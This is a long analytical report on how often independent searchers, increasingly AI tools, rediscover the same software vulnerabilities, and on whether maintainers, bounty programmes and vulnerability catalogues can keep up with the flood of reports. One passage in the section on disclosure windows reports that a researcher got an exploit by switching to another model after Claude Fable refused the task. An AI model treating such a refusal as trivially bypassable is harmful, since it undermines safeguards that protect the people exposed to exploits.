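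Rescorla thought *p* was low. He studied 1,391 vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002, and even his most optimistic estimate was that half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. He couldn't rule out that searching had no effect on the number of undiscovered flaws. If that many remain, two people are unlikely to find the same one, provided every flaw is equally likely to be found next. A critic on a mailing list doubted this, saying that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often bugs are rediscovered was an open question that needed more study.

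Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three finders, at least some of whom confirmed that they had worked independently. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft didn't always credit later finders and people had little reason to report a flaw once a patch was out. Ozment also listed reasons to expect rediscovery, including that searchers use similar tools and that many of them look for newly described kinds of flaws in the same popular programs.

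*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested Rescorla's other claim, that searching for vulnerabilities barely reduces the number left. The study traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them. Most (87) were already in the first version studied. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model estimated that people had found 68% of the vulnerabilities in that first version, which would leave about 42 still to be found.

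But estimates like this can be far too low. A year earlier, Ozment fitted two models to the first 39 flaws in nearly the same code, and they predicted totals of 43 and 50. The second study counted 87, although it also consulted more databases. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in OpenBSD for most of the period the second study covered, and nobody reported it.

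*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou et al.) later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but their developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code.

Two studies from 2017 produced very different rediscovery rates. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), the research organisation RAND obtained data on 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND divided those years into intervals and measured what share of the group's secret flaws other people had found and made public by the end of each one. The median share was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

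Ablon also reports that the flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A constant risk would have to be about 13% a year to produce that average, more than twice the median of 5.7%. One possible reason for the gap is that a median gives little weight to the occasional year in which many flaws become public.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted duplicate reports in the records of four software projects. They included only the more serious flaws and treated a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

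| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

### Why the rates differ

Other people had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report, whereas RAND's figure for three months is under 1%. The gap between the two studies is therefore not explained by their different time periods.

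A more likely explanation is that the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's flaws came from a skilled group that had chosen to keep them and had built working exploits for most of them. Many people search Chrome and Android, often with similar tools, and the flaws they report are probably easier to find. Rediscovery also varied with severity at the bounty company Bugcrowd, which told Herr and colleagues that its rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. If that pattern holds for AI searches, the minor flaws that now make up much of curl's workload will produce the most duplicate reports.

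Record-keeping also affects the rates. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper counted some flaws that Google's own fuzzing system had found more than once. Removing these and making other corrections lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. OpenSSL's rate is probably too low, because its records list only one finder for Heartbleed, which two groups discovered independently within days of each other. Counting both discoveries would raise the rate from 3.5% to about 5%.

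None of these studies measured how often attackers secretly find the same flaws as defenders, which is the probability in Rescorla's formula. Jason Healey of Columbia University made this objection to RAND's work in The Intercept (2017). RAND compared one secret collection with public knowledge, but critics of such collections worry about what criminals and other governments hold. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that RAND's data set is small and may be unusual. Ablon agrees that comparing several private collections would be better. Duplicate reports to Google or Mozilla also leave out attackers, who don't report flaws they want to exploit.

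### Repeat finds in 2026

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds complained that the Linux kernel's security mailing list had "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". He wrote that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else probably has too, according to Help Net Security. Ozment predicted this effect of shared tools. Torvalds gave no figures, so his remark doesn't show whether the rediscovery rate is now above the 2017 figure of 12.7%.

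One small comparison suggests that the rediscovery rate could be much higher. According to OpenAI, its Codex Security tool independently found the faulty code behind four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small network server, later fixed in a single release. Six flaws are too few for a reliable estimate, since the result is compatible with rates from about 22% to 96%.

Anthropic's ledger has the largest published count of duplicates, with 1,654 among its 7,349 entries in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic (2026) marks an entry "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the count can't be used to measure how often different searchers independently find the same bug.

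The ledger listed only two duplicates in early September, before Anthropic relabelled many of its earlier reports. In the November ledger, 24% of the findings were duplicates, excluding withdrawn entries. More scans with the same model may therefore find many of the same bugs again, but the duplicate rate gives little information about the bugs the model always misses.

The ledger's 419 withdrawn entries don't give a rediscovery rate either, because matching a known issue is only one reason an entry might be withdrawn.

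The 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence. Somebody else probably found most of these flaws while Anthropic was still holding them, though a developer can also remove a flaw by accident when rewriting code. If the 202 fixed findings that the ledger listed at the time are the right comparison, the share is about 9%, similar to the older rates for duplicate reports. Garrity expects more such cases as Anthropic's unreported findings age.

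For those 18 flaws, the late reports took up some of the maintainers' time but left no one exposed, because the fixes already existed. The danger is that an attacker could find one of the others first. Most of Anthropic's candidates are still unreported, largely because nobody has checked them yet. If some of them are real flaws and other people are searching the same code with similar models, Anthropic can't assume that they will stay secret for years, as the average flaw in RAND's collection did.

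### Estimating the bugs nobody has found

Researchers can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many bugs remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

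Suppose one search of a program finds 120 bugs and another finds 90, with 30 in common. The second search found 30 of the first search's 120 bugs, or a quarter. If it was equally good at finding all the other bugs, its 90 are a quarter of the total, which must be 360. As a formula,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 120 × 90 / 30 = 360,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each search found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together the searches found 180 different bugs, so an estimated 180 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance could put the true total anywhere from roughly 270 to 440.

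Suppose the program has the same number of bugs, but the two searchers use similar tools and so find more bugs in common.

| Bugs in common | Estimated total | Different bugs found | Estimated bugs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| 45 | 240 | 165 | 75 |
| 60 | 180 | 150 | 30 |

Doubling the overlap from 30 to 60 halves the estimated total number of bugs but cuts the estimated number remaining to a sixth. A project might conclude that its cleanup was nearly finished when most of the work remained.

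This can happen without any copying if the searchers find the same bugs easy. Suppose a program has 60 easy bugs and 300 hard ones. Two AI models both find all the easy bugs. The first also finds 20% of the hard ones and the second 10%, independently of each other. As before, they find 120 and 90 bugs, but now they have 66 in common: the 60 easy bugs and six of the hard ones. The formula gives a total of about 164 bugs instead of 360, and about 20 remaining instead of 216.

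Models with similar training data are likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses, and searchers often give them the same tools and start them on the same risky files. So the estimate is best read as the number of bugs that this kind of search can find. It may be about right for an attacker who uses the same models, but too low for one with a stronger model or a different method. Comparing an AI search with fuzzing or expert review would reduce this problem but not remove it, because some bugs are easy for everyone to find.

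Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Two teams will report few or no bugs in common if they divide the files between them, or if the second team leaves out bugs it knows the first has found. The published Firefox totals have this problem, because the 81 vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found were "previously unknown" and so can't include any that Mythos Preview had found earlier. For a fair comparison, both teams need to search the same version, since fixes and new code would otherwise change the stock of bugs between the two searches. They also need to work without knowing each other's results and report everything they find.

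Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same bug. Ozment warns that Microsoft may sometimes have treated two fairly different flaws as one, which would inflate the overlap. Treating two reports of the same flaw as separate bugs would reduce it.

Codex Security found four of the six dnsmasq flaws, which would imply, under the capture-recapture method, that it had found about two-thirds of all the flaws in the program. That estimate could be misleading if the people who found the six were also using AI, because the overlap may only reflect similarities between the tools.

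### Variants and recurring mistakes

A fixed flaw can lead researchers to similar ones. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches for omissions in the fixes and similar mistakes elsewhere. An announcement makes this search easier because a model can learn from the fix what kind of mistake to look for and often where to start.

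Defenders can do the same before attackers do. The Mythos Preview scan that found one vulnerability in curl used the project's past CVE records to look for variants. Stenberg has yet to see an AI report a completely new kind of flaw in curl. The tools find new examples of familiar errors, so a project's past flaws are a good guide to what they will find next.

The Stagefright flaws in Android's media software first became public in 2015. Some let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. The patch for one of the original flaws left many related ones open, and several of those appear as rediscoveries in Herr and colleagues' data. Two other people found one of them after its first finder had reported it.

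Attackers use variants too. Google's Project Zero found that six of the 24 zero-days known to have been exploited in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. These are shares of the flaws that attackers used, so they don't show how often a patch leaves a variant behind. If developers had patched 1,000 flaws and attackers had used variants of nine, the rate per patch would be 0.9%, even though variants made up half of the exploited flaws.

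A group of variants doesn't always mean that the code is unusually bad, because part of the rise in discoveries comes from extra attention. In 2004, searchers found 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries in about three months, after people started looking closely at how such software processes files.

When one kind of mistake keeps coming back, changing the design can be better than fixing each case. Curl's developers, for example, have been replacing pointers like the one behind the serious HTTP/2 flaw with identifiers that the program looks up each time. This is slightly slower, but it makes a logic mistake less likely to become a vulnerability.

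### A recurrence rate by class and component

To find out which mistakes keep coming back, a project can group its flaws by class, such as using memory after release, and by component, such as the HTTP/2 code. The recurrence rate for a group is

fixes followed by another confirmed flaw in the same group within *t* days / all fixes in that group that are at least *t* days old.

Suppose a project fixed 20 memory flaws in one component, all at least 90 days ago, and eight of those fixes were followed within 90 days by the discovery of another memory flaw in the same component. The recurrence rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

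That may be no more than chance. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study, the part of the kernel with the most flaws had 17 in seven and a half years, or about 2.3 a year. At that pace, if the flaws turned up at random, there would be a 43% chance of finding another within 90 days of each fix, even if the flaws had nothing to do with one another. The general formula is

expected recurrence = 1 − e^(−*λt*),

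where *λ* is the average number of flaws found per day in the group. A recurrence rate well above this suggests either that the fixes are too narrow or that each announcement draws searchers to the same code. To tell these apart, a project could scan a similar component just as thoroughly and compare the two.

What developers should change also depends on when each later flaw entered the code. If it was there before the first fix, they missed a variant and should search more widely when they write a patch. If it is newer, they have repeated the mistake, and a design change or an automatic check on new code would help more. If the original flaw has returned, they need a test for it.

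Curl already publishes most of the data for this calculation, because each advisory lists the flaw's class, the area of the code and the affected versions. However, the project has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, so its recurrence rate could fall without any improvement in the code. Including bugs of the same class that it doesn't classify as vulnerabilities would make rates from different years easier to compare.

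## Whether disclosure channels are full

The same few people have to handle every new flaw, variant and duplicate. In 2026 curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month, Google closed a bounty programme, and staff at the main US vulnerability database stopped trying to analyse every flaw it lists. These steps suggest but don't prove that the channels are full, because an overworked project can still turn many of its extra reports into fixes. It therefore helps to define "full" in a way that evidence could contradict.

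### Two tests of saturation

A recipient is saturated when further reports no longer lead to further fixes. One way to test this is to compare the growth of the two:

marginal yield = extra fixes / extra valid reports.

Suppose a project's valid reports rise from 40 to 80 a month and its fixes rise from 20 to 30. The marginal yield is 10 more fixes from 40 more reports, or 25%. The project's backlog grows faster, but the extra reports still make its users safer. If fixes stay at 20, the yield is zero and the project is saturated. If fixes drop to 15 because the maintainers spend so long reading reports, the extra reports do harm. Fixes lag behind reports, so the comparison needs several months of data.

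HackerOne's two accounts of its own data point to different answers. Rice reports a small rise in fixes, which would mean that customers were overloaded but not saturated. Aggarwal and Singh report that fixes fell by nearly half, which would mean that customers were past saturation.

The other test is whether finders hold back reports because the recipients can't handle more. Some maintainers did ask Anthropic to slow down. But Anthropic also holds back reports of real flaws because it and its partners have too few reviewers, which isn't evidence that maintainers are overloaded. OpenAI has a similar limit, since engineers in its Patch the Planet programme review findings before maintainers see them. Delays can also arise later, at the public catalogues that tell users about flaws, and hiring more analysts there won't help a maintainer who has no time to write a patch.

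### How fast reports arrive

GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) has the broadest first-hand figures, covering private reports to all the projects GitHub hosts. For a single project, Willison's *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone.

| Recipient | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Increase |
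|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, private reports | about 550 a week (January 2026) | over 3,000 a week (May 2026) | more than 5 times |
| rclone | about 20 in ten years | over 40 in a month | about 240 times |
| Linux kernel | 2–3 a week | 5–10 a day | 12 to 35 times |
| OpenSSL | 9 a month | 70 a month | about 8 times |
| curl | one or two a week (2024) | more than one a day | 4 to 5 times |

HackerOne's submissions rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers only one quarter, so it isn't directly comparable with the multiples in the table.

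Some of GitHub's increase may come from projects switching on private reporting, which more than 1.7 million repositories have now done. An increase in worthless reports is a less likely explanation. Requests to GitHub for CVE numbers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier, and GitHub still granted 91–94% of them. Craig-Wood says about three-quarters of rclone's reports contain something that needs attention.

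High arrival rates measure the load on a project, but a heavily loaded project may still be fixing more bugs. Stenberg wrote in June that curl was on course to publish more CVE records in the first half of 2026 than in the previous three years combined, so extra reports were clearly still leading to extra fixes.

The load falls most heavily on large projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they receive are low quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. These projects also had the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers worry most about burnout, while those on smaller projects worry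 most about code quality.

The survey covered code changes, though, and vulnerability reports may follow a different pattern. A small project may also get few reports but have only one person to read them, so counting reports per active maintainer would show more clearly which projects are most overloaded.

### Pauses, closures and new rules

Curl's pause in July 2026 was an accidental experiment. Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private email. Curl can issue its own CVE numbers, and the CVE programme requires issuers to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the organisation above curl in the programme could issue any urgent numbers, but nobody needed one.

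Curl paused vulnerability reports for July. It fixed 0.9 vulnerabilities a week in the release that covered that month, down from 2.3 before, and then 3.7 a week in the next release. Some maintainers also took holidays in July, so the comparison isn't clean, but the drop suggests that curl had still been turning reports into fixes and wasn't saturated, since a saturated project would have fixed just as many without new reports. The later rise suggests that the pause mostly postponed the work. Stenberg expected a rush of held-back reports afterwards, with more duplicates than usual.

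The maintainers were keeping up by working at a pace they couldn't sustain. They felt relieved within days of the pause and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. The number of fixes can therefore look good until an overworked maintainer quits. Stenberg would like to repeat the break, and several other projects took one too.

The bounty closures are harder to interpret. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused in 2026, and Google closed its open-source bounty to new submissions in October. A shortage of people to handle reports could explain both decisions. But a programme that pays for each flaw can also run out of money when flaws become easier to find, and a company with its own AI tools has less reason to pay outsiders for findings.

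The requests to Anthropic are more direct evidence, because the maintainers said they needed time to design patches. But a maintainer who asks one finder to slow down may be reacting to a large batch, and might be able to handle the same number of reports if they were spread over several months.

### Backlogs in the public catalogues

Security tools check the software on a machine against public catalogues of known flaws and warn the owner about any matches. If a catalogue falls behind, some owners won't hear about a fix that already exists.

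The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details such as severity scores and affected products to CVE records. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database. NIST analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the queue kept growing. NIST's Harold Booth said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

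On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began giving priority to certain groups, such as flaws in software it classes as critical. It still lists the others but marks them "lowest priority", and users can email to request an analysis. It also no longer routinely writes its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

The backlog has been harder to follow since then, because NIST moved every unanalysed record from before 1 March into a "not scheduled" category. At its 2025 pace, NIST would have analysed roughly 36,000 records by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the year's total of new CVE records by then at 97,664 on one count and 100,222 on another. That would leave more than 60,000 of this year's records unanalysed, over twice the backlog at the end of 2025. NIST may have sped up since 2025, and many of these flaws may not be worth analysing.

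AI didn't start the backlog in the National Vulnerability Database. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) summarises a government inspector's findings that the contract for the database's analysts lapsed in February 2024 and that NIST had no replacement ready despite two years' notice. The backlog had reached about 13,000 records by the time a new contract was in place, and it passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. Analysts spent much of their effort on severity scores, although nearly 80% of submissions already had one. CISA was also running an overlapping programme, and the same contractor often did the same tasks on the same flaws for both.

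Better management would have helped, but probably not enough for the volume in 2026. The inspector expected the year's total to pass 60,000. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks vulnerabilities and exploitation, counted 57,883 in the first eight months, so the mid-November totals imply the daily rate more than doubled in the autumn.

Zero Day Clock attributes part of the growth in CVE records to the programme letting more organisations issue numbers. That can't explain the growth at a single issuer. GitHub received more CVE requests in May 2026 than the 2,903 records it published in all of 2025 (*A year of open source vulnerability trends*).

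GitHub's advisory database is a better test of AI's effect than the NVD, since it had no lapsed contract. Its staff check which package a flaw affects, which versions contain it and whether the report is a duplicate. This takes a few minutes if the advisory is complete. If the advisory has no version range, or the sources contradict each other, someone has to work out the facts from the code's history.

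In May 2026 GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, up from about 270 a month two years earlier. Review times still grew to about a week, and then to several weeks for many advisories. By the first test, GitHub was overloaded but far from saturated. Some of the load was avoidable, because people request CVE numbers for flaws they don't plan to publish.

GitHub automatically warns developers about a flaw once its advisory is reviewed, so delays in review mean that users hear about new flaws later. Craig-Wood says that rclone used to get a CVE number in two or three days but now waits three or four weeks, so he releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes. However, GitHub has left most advisories unreviewed for years. It reviewed only about 8% of the 288,604 advisories published on its site between 2019 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories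 move faster than others*.

### How a private disclosure window fails

A private window works if the maintainer fixes the flaw before the deadline and no attacker learns of it first. A high volume of reports makes both less likely.

Suppose a project receives 30 valid reports a month, can fix 20 and handles them in order. The wait for a fix grows by half a month every month. After two months, new reports wait longer than 30 days. After six, they wait longer than 90, so every new report misses a 90-day disclosure deadline, although the project still fixes 20 flaws a month. Shortening the deadline to 30 days makes the failures start four months earlier and doesn't by itself produce more fixes. The project can protect its users better by fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

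Secrecy also gets harder as more people know. If each of *n* organisations has an independent chance *q* of leaking the secret, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of breaking an embargo, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for 10 organisations, 40% for 50 and 87% for 200. Jericho (2026) argues in *vulnerability embargos are dead* that too many vendors depend on the Linux kernel for a fully coordinated release to be possible.

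A public fix can also reveal a secret flaw, as happened with Dirty Frag in the Linux kernel. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, followed the usual practice for Linux networking code by posting the fix publicly but telling only a closed group that it concerned security. Someone else noticed the change, recognised that it fixed a security flaw and said so publicly. Kim then concluded that the flaw was no longer secret and published the details with a working exploit.

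Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that AI makes this kind of discovery routine. After OCaml developers shared a security patch for discussion, his website received matching attack attempts within about ten minutes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts used a standard trick for reaching private files, which automated scanners try all over the web. More persuasively, he found the exploit with his own AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one company's safeguards are not much of an obstacle.

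Some maintainers now doubt that keeping flaws secret is worthwhile. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list in April that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw that came from AI research, and to stop handling such flaws privately. Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Linux kernel developers and the makers of three DNS servers appeared to agree. The evidence on rediscovery does not fully support Stanley's assumption.

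### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) gives much of the timeline. The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. At its request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and found an exploitable flaw on 11 August.

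Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently. According to the timeline Willison reproduces, Wiz reported them on 24 August, and PHP acknowledged the reports on 21 September. The developers planned to release the fixes on 22 October but brought the release forward by a day after details came out early, on the 20th.

The PHP case is better evidence that some repairs are hard than that PHP had too many reports. Calif found its flaw in 12 days, but the repair took another 71 because, OpenAI says, it required major changes to PHP's engine. Wiz's four-week wait for an acknowledgement looks like a sign of a full channel, but the Foundation had started working with Calif and OpenAI before Wiz wrote.

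It also shows what shorter disclosure windows could do. The fixes came 58 days after Wiz's report.

| Policy | Window | Result for a 58-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero until 1 February 2027 | 90 days | 32 days to spare |
| Project Zero from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | 2 days to spare |
| Project Zero from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | 28 days late |
| Anthropic from 2027, critical and high severity | generally 30 days | 28 days late, unless extended |
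| OpenAI | no fixed deadline | no deadline to miss |

A strict 30-day window would have ended on 23 September, two days after PHP acknowledged the report and four weeks before a fix existed. Short windows better suit flaws that developers can repair quickly, so a policy needs exceptions for cases like this one.

At least one attacker knew about the flaws before the early disclosures. Amazon's decoy systems detected attempts to exploit them before the announcement, according to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu*, and a cloud provider dated one attempt to four days before the patch. Either an attacker found the flaws independently or someone with advance knowledge revealed information about them. In both cases, keeping the flaws secret for longer would have given that attacker more time.

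Publishing the fixes was also risky, because attackers could study them. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that security agencies, including the US National Security Agency, advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to take their systems offline, and that some European government sites did so. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys but no mass exploitation.

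The emergency response may have prevented worse harm, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit reliably. Five days is too short to be sure, since attackers first exploit many flaws months after publication. PHP 8.1 and older versions won't get official fixes, so sites that use them stay exposed unless they upgrade or find another fix.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

After the PHP case, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

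1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for variants.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
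5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

An organisation's claim to early notice depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. The group reconsiders its timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it or the repair stalls.

Telling most organisations late is sensible, because it shortens the time a large group has to keep the secret. The plan also gives distributors and hosting companies the time they need to prepare. But every stage takes work from maintainers and their partners. The PHP response lasted about two months and involved several governments. OpenAI expects similar findings to increase sharply, and a procedure that takes this much work can cover only a few at once. The procedure also doesn't help with the minor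 flaws that make up most of curl's reports.

OpenAI hasn't settled how long disclosure windows should be, or how to protect people using versions that no longer get updates. It has also suggested constantly scanning the whole internet and either alerting the owners of vulnerable sites or patching the sites automatically. Automatic patching could greatly shorten exposure, but a patch that breaks a program would break it on many sites before anyone had tested the patch.

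### Handling minor flaws in public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked finders to submit low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub. Only high- and critical-severity flaws stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly judged to be below high severity, so most reports no longer need private handling. Stenberg says the number of reports is the only reason for the change.

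A curl maintainer first labels each public issue for assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The project adds a fix to the code as soon as the fix works, but publishes the security advisory and the full CVE record only with the next release, which may be several weeks later.

Stenberg hopes outsiders will help judge reports and check fixes. Researchers already use AI to search curl's fixes for omissions after every announcement, and under the new rules they can do this before a release. Companies that distribute curl can also prepare earlier. Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less if other people are likely to find it anyway.

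The main drawback is that attackers can read the same pages. If curl releases a version every eight weeks and developers finish fixes at random times, a fix is public for four weeks on average before any release contains it. An attacker who watches the project's code can learn about a flaw well before a company that relies on a catalogue. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers somewhat more time, so he limits the practice to less serious flaws.

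A flaw with a low rating can still be dangerous, because attackers can combine it with others. Stenberg thinks a finder is unlikely to post a severe flaw publicly by mistake, since finders almost never understate a problem. But sometimes nobody recognises how serious a flaw is until others have examined it, and if the discussion was public, it can't be made private at that point.

The benefits seem to outweigh this risk for most minor flaws in curl, particularly as many depend on unlikely combinations of options. A flaw like PHP's is different, because so many sites needed the fix at once. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's case for faster patches and releases, which would shorten the time between a fix becoming public and its release. But more frequent releases also give users more updates to test.

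Handling reports publicly may not reduce the maintainers' work. Stenberg says each report takes as much work as before, and he hopes only to share that work among more people. Curl could check whether this happens by counting how many public reports outsiders assess or fix. Stenberg also considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but finders can appeal under the CVE programme's rules, and someone else would then issue the CVE record.

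### Measuring saturation

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports withheld | confirmed findings that a finder has not sent, grouped by reason | duplicates inflate the count |
| Share unpatched when the window closes | reports without a public fix at the deadline / all reports that have reached their deadline | an extension can hide a missed deadline |
| Leaks before a fix | private flaws that become public or come under attack before the fix / all flaws handled privately | nobody notices some leaks |
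| Delay from fix to advisory | days from the first release with the fix to the public advisory | fixes that never get an advisory drop out of the average |

By November, outside firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported to maintainers after their review. That gap is a starting point for the first measure. Only the findings Anthropic held back at a maintainer's request, or because a project had stopped taking reports, would be evidence that disclosure channels are full, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many there were.

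At least 61% of Anthropic's reports from before 22 May still had no known patch in November, which gives a rough figure for the second measure. The measure should use the original deadlines and count extensions separately, because otherwise a finder could reduce the share to zero by extending every deadline.

PHP and Dirty Frag both count as leaks, but nobody publishes how many private disclosures stayed secret. Two leaks in ten private disclosures would be alarming, but two in a thousand would suggest that the system mostly works. Each quarter, finders could report how many of their disclosures leaked and how many stayed secret, without naming any project.

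Curl aims to publish each advisory at the same time as the fixed release. Rclone waits three or four weeks just for a CVE number. But publishing quickly helps users only if they can act on the information. VulnCheck's decoys recorded an attack on one industrial refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in the NVD, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the controller in March.

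## How the measures could be collected

Measuring repair requires the date someone reported each flaw, the date a fix became available, and a count of the flaws that still have no fix. Existing records contain much of this for open-source software, but they include little about how long people spend on reports and nothing about the flaws that every searcher misses. Measuring those requires new studies.

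### Records that already exist

Since late October 2026, curl has produced unusually good public data on how a project handles minor flaws. Stenberg explains that the team labels a report "vuln:ASSESS" while assessing it, then replaces that label with "vuln:NONE", "vuln:LOW" or "vuln:MEDIUM" after reaching a decision. GitHub logs the time of each change, so anyone can calculate how many days an assessment takes and how many reports end up with each label. The labels don't show how many hours of work an assessment took. High-severity flaws also stay private, and "vuln:NONE" covers both plain bugs and false alarms.

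Bounty platforms log every report from arrival to closure, but most of their records are private and the status labels can mislead. For example, if a finder reports a real low-severity flaw to curl through HackerOne, the maintainers now close the report as "informative" and ask the finder to resubmit it on GitHub. Counting valid reports on HackerOne alone would therefore show curl's share falling even if the reports were just as accurate, and adding the two sources together would count the flaw twice.

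Git, which most projects use to track code changes, stores a time for each change, but that time comes from the contributor's computer and can be wrong. GitHub's record of when a maintainer merged the change is more reliable. An analyst also has to decide what counts as a fix. In Anthropic's glossary, a flaw is patched once a patch "has landed", while its dashboard refers to fixes that maintainers have "created and released". In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, that difference would have changed the count from 55 to 14.

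CVE records and advisories are easy to collect in bulk, but they don't correspond one to one with flaws. On Anthropic's dashboard, one finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two CVE records, and one in the network analyser Wireshark has both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. Mozilla, by contrast, groups many bugs in one record. A record can also be dated weeks after the fix, as with curl's minor flaws.

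Catalogues of exploited flaws differ greatly in what they include, so anyone tracking exploitation over time has to use the same one throughout. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that CISA had listed only about 200 exploited flaws by mid-November, against roughly 95,000 CVE records assigned in 2026. That is 0.2%, far below the rate from VulnCheck's broader catalogue. Other information appears only in prose. For example, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other machines, wrote in a release note that researchers had independently found several flaws that AI tools had already identified, but they didn't give a number.

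### What a hash ledger can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic writes a file and publishes the file's hash, computed with a standard method called SHA-3-512. The file names the project and the exact version of the code, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and gives any severity ratings. It also contains a hash of the proof of concept.

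An outsider can save a copy of the ledger today to check a finding later. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the file. The outsider then computes the file's hash and looks for that hash in the saved copy. A match proves that the file existed, word for word, on the day the copy was saved.

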